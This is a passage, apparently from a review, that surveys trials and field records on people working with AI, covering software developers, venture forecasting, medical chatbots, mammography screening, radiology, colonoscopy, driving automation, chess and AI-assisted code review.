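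In later focus groups, members of the assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times did not differ significantly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a similar mistake in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

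The METR trial tested only augmentation, measured by speed. It used tools from early 2025 and is now mostly of historical interest. In February 2026, METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speed-up. It considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they might have had to do unaided. Augmentation will be harder to measure if the people who rely on AI most refuse to join the comparison group.

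### Forecasting which ventures will raise money

Adding human judgement lowered the best model's accuracy in a forecasting tournament. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a preprint, used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. People and models made their forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone knew how much each project would raise, so no model could have learned the answers in training. They all read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

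Each language model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, and these 870 comparisons produced a ranking. Csaszar and colleagues also had 346 managers, recruited online, make three comparisons each, and pooled these into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or other digital help.

Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its correlation with the amounts raised. A perfect ranking would score 1, and guessing would average 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45, the worst investor 0.04 and the pooled managers 0.19. Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67.

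This tests complementarity, but it combines the investor's and Gemini's forecasts only by calculation. The investor never saw Gemini's forecast or discussed it with anyone. Csaszar and colleagues accept that live collaboration might have produced a gain.

The arithmetic of averaging goes a long way towards explaining the loss. If two rankings have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the outcome and *c* with each other, averaging them with equal weight gives a correlation of roughly

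$$\frac{r_1+r_2}{\sqrt{2(1+c)}}$$

For scores of 0.74 and 0.45, simple averaging gives a result above 0.74 only if *c* is below about 0.29. Csaszar and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 between the investors and the top models. At 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, which is the score of the merged ranking. If that was the correlation for this pair, the investor would have added almost nothing even under the best possible weighting, because Gemini's ranking already reflected nearly everything useful in hers. At 0.2, simple averaging would have raised the score to about 0.77.

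Much of this overlap may come from the study's design, which gave the investors no information that the models lacked. An investor who had met the founders would have had extra information, like the participants who could see a photograph of the house they were pricing. Gemini also set a demanding standard, because it was the best of about 20 models and nobody could have known that in advance. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, the ranking of the models was only moderately similar (a correlation of 0.54). A firm choosing its model beforehand might have chosen a weaker one, which would have given the investor more chance to help.

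The results also depend on the measure. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so someone who wants to back the winners needs to get the top of the list right, and mistakes lower down matter less. The managers' top five projects raised 85 per cent as much as the true top five, close to the results of the better models, while the best investor's top five raised only 50 per cent. The managers beat every investor on this measure, even though their full ranking was hardly better than chance.

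### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a much larger loss and identified where it occurred. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about someone falling ill at home. Participants had to choose the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted health website.

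When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 and 44.2 per cent of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. The chatbots therefore did not provide even augmentation.

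| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the scenario and the model's replies. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the person's first message left out information the model needed, though in 7 of those the person mentioned further symptoms later. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

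At least another 34 points were lost between the model's replies and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct. Picking from the model's suggestions at random would have worked almost as well, so most participants could not tell the good suggestions from the bad.

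A patient could not get the 94.9 per cent score by leaving the decision to the model, because somebody still has to describe her symptoms. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. Even two models talking to each other therefore lost a great deal of information, though less than people did.

Tests of the models alone would have missed how poorly people did when using them. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20 per cent. Exam results are therefore the wrong evidence for a regulator deciding whether to approve a medical chatbot, and Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before release. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer answers, but higher exam scores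 would not show that they do.

### Who led, and what people could check

| Experiment | Stronger alone | Who decided | What people could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering (Baek and colleagues) | Nearly equal | Person | Sales and deliveries after each order | Complementarity |
| Research checking (Brodeur and colleagues) | Probably people | Person | Whether the numbers matched, but not which errors they had missed | No augmentation |
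| Software (METR) | Not measured | Person | Code in projects they knew well | Slower work in 2025 |
| Venture forecasts (Csaszar and colleagues) | AI | Averaging rule | Nothing until fundraising closed | Worse than the AI |
| Medical scenarios (Bean and colleagues) | AI, given the full scenario | Person | Little without medical knowledge | No augmentation |

The relative strength of the person and the AI does not explain all of these results. In the pooled experiments with older systems, teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, but the researchers assisted by ChatGPT did not. The only clear gain came where the person and the AI were almost equal and people could quickly see the results of their decisions. Players who followed bad advice ran out of stock or were left with too much, and could be more careful with the next order, while researchers who missed a coding error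 got no such feedback. This fits the suggestion that feedback helps people learn when to trust an AI, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

The evidence on whether the person or the AI should lead is better, because two of the experiments assigned the lead at random. Stock players who could only advise the model every four periods did worse than those who placed each order themselves, and slightly worse than the model alone. The researchers did far better when ChatGPT assisted them than when it was in charge. A rule that kept the decision with a person would have improved the results on these tasks and with these models.

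However, both experiments severely limited what people could do when the AI led. Neither tested an arrangement in which an AI agent does the work and a person can inspect, question or redo any part of it.

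## Clinical trials of shared work between doctors and AI

The largest randomised trial of doctors sharing work with an AI system was in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but radiologists are scarce. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI system could replace much of the second reading without causing more cancers to be missed.

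### How MASAI divided the reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas.

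About 90 per cent of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review. For every 100 women, the AI group therefore needed about 110 readings (one each for 90 women and two each for the other 10) instead of 200, or 45 per cent fewer. This is close to the 44 per cent reduction given in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, so almost all of the saving came from the rule that decided whether an examination got one reader or two. The saving in hours may differ.

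The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 cancers).

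MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, in this case 20 per cent. The ratio of the new method's interval cancer rate to the old one's was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, and an 18 per cent rise would mean about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases".

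The evidence that screening with AI found more cancers is stronger. Radiologists working with the AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29 per cent. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the extra detection did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

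### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient. She then goes through unnecessary treatment, and no test can show afterwards that she was overdiagnosed.

The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 420 and 355. Random assignment to groups of nearly equal size means both should have started with about the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. The remaining 65 or so must be a mixture of chance, cancers that the control group's doctors would find at a later screening, and cancers that would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot show how much each contributed.

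The rise in sensitivity does not settle the question either, because overdiagnosed cancers count as successes in that calculation. Even with the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of about 78 per cent, so more than half of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

There is a reasonable case that most of those extra cancers mattered. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. Screening is meant to find small invasive tumours early, but some of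 them grow too slowly to matter, so we cannot tell from tumour type alone how many women benefited.

MASAI has not reported results on deaths from breast cancer. A difference in mortality would take many more years to appear and might need an even larger trial. The trial also does not show whether radiologists keep their skill at working without AI, a concern that colonoscopy records have since made more pressing.

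### The missing AI-only arm

MASAI compared screening by two human readers with screening by an AI and one or two human readers. The arrangement with AI did better on most of the outcomes measured and took far less work. This is augmentation in the terms used here, although it is unusual in that the human-only arrangement used more people.

The trial does not show complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. The AI might have done better or worse than the radiologists who used it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one commercial system outperformed 61 per cent of 101 radiologists in earlier reading studies. It also reports that AI systems did about as well as the original readers on past screening cases. Given these results, it isn't safe to assume that the AI alone would have done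 worse than the radiologists in the trial.

The scores used for sorting cannot fill the gap. If the clinic had recalled every woman whose mammogram scored 10, it would have recalled about 10 per cent of all the women screened. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was 2.2 per cent with AI and 2.0 per cent without. The radiologists clearly screened out many false alarms at that threshold, but a developer who wanted the AI to work alone would choose a stricter threshold.

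Researchers could estimate how well the AI performs alone, without putting anyone at risk, by running it on the control group's stored mammograms at a fixed threshold and comparing its results with the cancers that doctors later found. This would somewhat understate its accuracy, because a tumour that only the AI detected would count as a false alarm if it caused no symptoms within two years.

### How radiologists weighed AI predictions

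An experiment can include comparisons that a screening programme leaves out. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The AI had no access to the histories and gave a probability for each possible abnormality. The researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

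The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent of the way towards the AI's, but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and the best possible combination of radiologist and AI would have outperformed the AI alone.

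The average conceals two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it was unsure. Somebody who combined information correctly would never lose on average by receiving more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. The model that fits their data best is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.88\,\log\frac{h}{1-h} + 0.26\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{r}{1-r}\right)$$

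Here *h* is the radiologist's own probability, *a* is the AI's, *r* is the share of patients who have the abnormality, and *p* is the radiologist's probability after seeing the AI's. The bracket measures how far *a* departs from *r*. The weights of 0.88 and 0.26 mean that she keeps most of her own view and gives the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight.

Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have the abnormality and she thinks this patient has a 30 per cent chance of it.

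| AI's probability | Her new estimate under the model | Correct if the AI's evidence is independent of hers | Correct if the AI adds nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% | 79% | 30% |

In the first row, she adjusts her judgment in the right direction but by too little, unless the AI's advice gives her no new information. The same under-reliance appeared in the clinical studies with strong AI systems.

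The second row shows a different error. She treats the AI's figure of 50 per cent as evidence of disease because it is five times the ordinary rate, even though it sounds like "don't know". But the AI may only have reacted to the same shadow on the X-ray that had already raised her own estimate from 10 to 30 per cent, in which case she counts the shadow twice. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI gave between 20 and 60 per cent, although combining the two estimates correctly would have lowered them.

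Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore fix only part of the problem, and could make the double counting worse. Alex Moehring, one of the economists who ran the experiment, suggested two remedies in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. One is to train people to combine probabilities, which he called hard. The other is to train the AI on what people are not already looking at, so that its evidence is more independent of theirs. This second remedy resembles the complementary image classifier described earlier.

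### Why assign cases instead of advising on them

Given how radiologists actually behaved, Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. This is a form of deferral, with assisted reading as a third option.

When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, its predictions improved the radiologists' readings, but the AI did better still by itself. When the AI was unsure, unassisted radiologists did better than either the AI alone or radiologists who saw its predictions. An assisted radiologist was therefore the best choice in few cases. Radiologists also took about 4 per cent longer to read a case when they saw the AI's prediction.

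The best division of work between radiologists and AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything, because a human reading costs about $10. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in about 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. For lung opacities (areas that look too white on the X-ray), Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the most accurate division would lead to better decisions than radiologists working alone and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per case.

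This result depends on the mistakes radiologists made in combining information. Without those mistakes, the best plan would send many more cases to a radiologist with AI advice. The participants saw fifty worked examples before they started, but they had no months-long training or feedback on how their past decisions had turned out. The AI was an academic model published in 2019, and expert opinion served as the standard for accuracy because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

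Another weakness is that no radiologist worked under this division of cases, which Agarwal and colleagues calculated from readings they had already collected. A radiologist who knows that the AI has taken the easy cases might expect more disease in the rest, or try harder.

### A division tested on new people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) addressed that weakness, though in fact-checking rather than medicine. In the first stage, 1,501 people recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true, adjusted to match how often such statements were true. The researchers used the answers to estimate how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence, and used those estimates to design several ways of sharing the work. They then tested these designs on a new group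 and compared the results with their predictions.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People with AI advice on every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% |

AI advice on every statement produced augmentation but left people one percentage point below the AI. With the same AI and the same kind of participants, dividing the statements between people and the AI produced complementarity, with a small but statistically clear gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone. It also cut the human time spent per statement by more than half compared with advising on every statement.

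After the AI had handled its share of the statements, advising people on the rest added only 0.2 points, a difference easily explained by chance. Uncertain predictions did not harm these participants as they had the radiologists, but gave them almost no benefit. Such predictions provide little information, and people did well enough on those statements by themselves.

The two experiments point to different reasons why people underuse AI. In the radiology model, the main cause is that radiologists give the AI too little weight. In the fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. If overconfidence is the usual cause, teaching users how accurate the AI is will not help much, but showing them their own error rate might.

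The follow-up also uses the earlier participants' behaviour, rather than a new experiment, to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best division would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. This suggests that on some tasks the human share may shrink until accuracy is no longer a reason to keep it.

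### Doctors with chatbots

The best-known medical study of language models is now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses.

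Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have slightly raised or slightly lowered physicians' scores. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

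The trial did not test whether doctors were too proud to listen to the model, though many people read the result as proof that they were. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, notes that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory and that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause. The physicians may also have been poor at prompting, a possibility Goh and colleagues discussed. A written case also favours the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. The members of the public who described symptoms to chatbots in their own words lost much of the models' accuracy when they had to choose those facts themselves.

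A later trial from an overlapping line of research had a better result. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports on 92 physicians, half of them using GPT-4, who decided how to manage five patient cases. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), but the physicians using it also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Stopping to consider the model's suggestions may have helped partly by giving them more time to think. Joint work may also suit choosing a treatment plan better than diagnosis, because the model can suggest options the physician missed. The two trials differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations.

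*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, attributed the disappointing 2024 result to the workflow. Its researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to collaborate on diagnostic reasoning, so the trial tested a way of working together and not just access to a chatbot. Redesigning the workflow by changing who gives a reading first may not be enough. In one version of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists always gave their own reading before they saw the AI's, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnoses.

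### Two treatments under one name

MASAI and the chest X-ray experiment both kept a doctor in the loop, but the radiologists did different jobs. In the experiment, radiologists received AI advice on every case and had to judge how much to rely on it. In MASAI, the AI's main contribution was to set how much human attention each mammogram received, which did not depend on anyone weighing a probability correctly.

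The AI in MASAI also gave advice by marking the images, and the trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so nobody knows how many of the extra cancers came from each. A trial with separate groups for sorting, marks and both would show this. ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, suggests that AI might help without advising anyone. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any examination the AI scored above a set risk level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This worked better than conventional reading.

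A hospital or regulator therefore cannot use evidence for one arrangement to approve another. MASAI supports removing the second reader from about nine in ten mammograms in a programme like Sweden's, but not removing the first reader. It also provides little evidence about a chatbot that offers a doctor an opinion on every patient.

The difference also affects how much accuracy would be lost under a rule requiring a human decision. MASAI already meets such a rule, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The division that Agarwal and colleagues favour is a form of deferral, in which the AI decides some cases alone, so it would have to change. Those cases would go back to a radiologist, probably with the AI's prediction attached, and that arrangement was less accurate where the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. A hospital might still prefer it, since a person who looks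 at every image may notice rare failures that don't show up in average accuracy, but neither study was designed to measure how often that happens.

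## Records of everyday use in medicine, driving, chess and software

A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's rare failures needs them to still be able to spot those failures without the AI's help. The MASAI trial did not show whether radiologists keep that ability. Doctors might lose it over months or years, and records of everyday use can cover that much time.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

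In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspected growths on her screen as she works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who averaged 28 years' experience. The clinics introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compares colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

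The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent. A clinic that compared days with and without AI would see a gain of 2.9 points and call it augmentation. But the rate on AI days was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced, though chance could explain that difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, if doctors in the control group had already become used to it.

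Examinations at the clinics also rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said that tiredness or a tighter schedule could have lowered detection. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill, rather than change their habits, in three months. Detection fell most, by about 12 percentage points, at the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent. Some of that fall would be expected if the clinic's previous three months had been unusually good.

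It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination both before and after the change, and they found six cancers before it and eight after. The study was too small to settle the question, but the additional growths they missed may have been mostly the less dangerous ones.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a less alarming interpretation, "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and pay more attention to the rest of the job. They still recommended regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to provide a definitive answer.

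### Attempts to find the same effect

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
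|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (larger polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (larger polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times those before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval rules out a fall as large as the Polish one, where the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69.

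Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without the AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also would not show a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

A Japanese study matches the Polish conditions more closely. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, but doctors may have improved over those years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

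*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That study's finding is a warning, but later work has not confirmed it. The doctors in the study had trained without AI, and the effect on beginners may differ. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better independent performance later, but it covered only six doctors.

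The benefit of AI can also fade within a day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (2026) analysed 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. In a doctor's first three examinations of the day, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9 per cent with AI and 39.4 per cent without. From the fourth onwards, it was 39.9 per cent with AI and 40.9 per cent without. Repeated alerts may have tired the doctors, although patients seen later in the day may also have differed.

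### Watching a car that rarely fails

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. This gives drivers the job of monitoring, which Fitts and colleagues thought people did badly.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for a safety benefit from partial automation in police crash records from 17 American states between 2013 and 2022. She works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with only a system to stop the car drifting out of its lane.

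Among Nissans, cars with automatic emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than cars without crash-avoidance features, and cars that also had partial automation had 62 per cent fewer. Something other than the automation, either in the cars or their drivers, probably explains the difference between these two groups, because Cicchino found the same advantage on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would rarely use the automation. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since they were more common on the Nissans with partial automation and the difference in crash rates was largest in the dark.

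The records do not show whether the automation was on when a car crashed. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The study therefore gives no convincing evidence of a benefit, but it also does not show that partial automation is dangerous. IIHS (2024) quotes David Harkey, the institute's president, calling partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

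Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. The person drives, and the system brakes only when she seems about to hit something. Fitts and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 1951, in which the machine monitors the person. Earlier studies cited by Cicchino found that automatic braking, combined with a collision warning, cuts rear-end crashes by up to half. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that the benefits of such features add up in Mazda vehicles that have several of them. Driving therefore offers good evidence for joint work, but mainly where the machine is the backup.

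### Why driverless cars are a poor comparison

Driverless cars have no one who has to watch the road. The best-known insurance comparison between them and human drivers is *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), which covers the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in American cities. It reports nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, and estimates that human drivers would have had 78 property-damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. The differences are large, but the injury figure rests on only two claims, and Waymo conducted the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

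This reduction of about 90 per cent and the missing benefit from partial automation come from different kinds of comparison, so together they don't show that the human watcher is the problem. Cicchino compared cars of the same make with and without one feature, and many of the cars without it already had emergency braking. Di Lillo and colleagues compared a company's professionally maintained fleet with privately driven cars.

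Partial automation and driverless taxis are also used on different roads. Interstate highways carried 26 per cent of American mileage in 2021 but had only 10 per cent of the crashes, so they had about a third as many crashes per mile as other roads. If drivers used a system only on interstates, it would appear to make driving about three times as safe even if it did nothing. Driverless taxis have done most of their driving on city streets, so a simple comparison of crash rates would favour partial automation.

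Regulators' data do not solve this problem. Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving either kind of automation, but it does not collect matching mileage. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data also learns of more crashes than one that depends on customers' complaints. A fair test would run the same automated car on the same roads with and without a person watching it.

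### How long chess teams stayed ahead

Chess offers a longer record, and every game has a clear result. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed entrants any computer help they liked. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), former world champion Garry Kasparov reports that two American amateurs using three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. He credited their skill in "coaching" the machines to examine the right positions deeply. The amateurs apparently contributed a good way of choosing between the programs' suggestions rather than superior knowledge of chess.

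Human help still seemed useful in chess in 2014. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that human-computer teams had won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle and computers playing alone had won 42. These totals are weak evidence, because they don't show how many games each side played or how good the computers were. If they are a fair guide, human help was still useful 17 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so a machine can overtake the best human long before human help stops being useful.

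The date when that help stopped mattering is harder to establish. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, without human games, so its success weakened the idea that programs needed human understanding to fill their gaps. But no human-computer team took part, so the match does not establish when human help stopped mattering. That help most likely became less useful during the late 2010s, though this is inferred from the programs' growing strength rather than measured.

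The advantage of adding a person probably faded because the stronger the program, the fewer bad changes a person can make to its moves before doing more harm than good. Correspondence chess allows computer help and gives players days for each move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws, which also leaves less to gain. A person may still find a better move than the program's first choice without changing the result, so the results can't prove that people add nothing.

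### More code than people can review

In software, unlike chess, somebody has to decide what is worth making. Software development also has human oversight built in, since a developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague can read and question before it is merged into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had a target of doubling output with AI. Merged work roughly doubled. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

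These percentages understate the change. If the number of pull requests doubled from 100 to 200, the number with a human review rose by about half, from 89 to 136, while the number that went through without one rose almost sixfold, from 11 to 64.

Reviewers seem to have kept scrutinising the AI's code. After He and colleagues controlled for author, month and size, pull requests written by AI were just as likely as others to get a human review, and they took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to merging. Late in the study, the company began bypassing its reviewers by sending work through AI review and automatic approval. This let it keep up, although the reviewers had not become faster. The data compare one company before and after it adopted AI, and the pressure to double output came at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects.

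Records from other projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of merged pull requests with no sign of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people caused it. Among "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. Because the rate was already low at the start, AI cannot explain all of the difference from other groups.

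*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests made by a person together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. For people with no established ownership of the code, the figure was 87 per cent (11,817 of 13,618). Pull requests by AI alone got more attention, and only 1.3 per cent were closed without a comment or review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that four of five agents drew more comments than human developers. But all five had their work merged faster on average, perhaps because people gave them simpler tasks.

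One possible explanation is that reviewers look closely at work they know came from a machine, but less closely when a person has put her name to it. These studies were not designed to test that explanation. If it is true, joint work could weaken oversight, because each person may assume the other has already checked the code.

### From code to finished software

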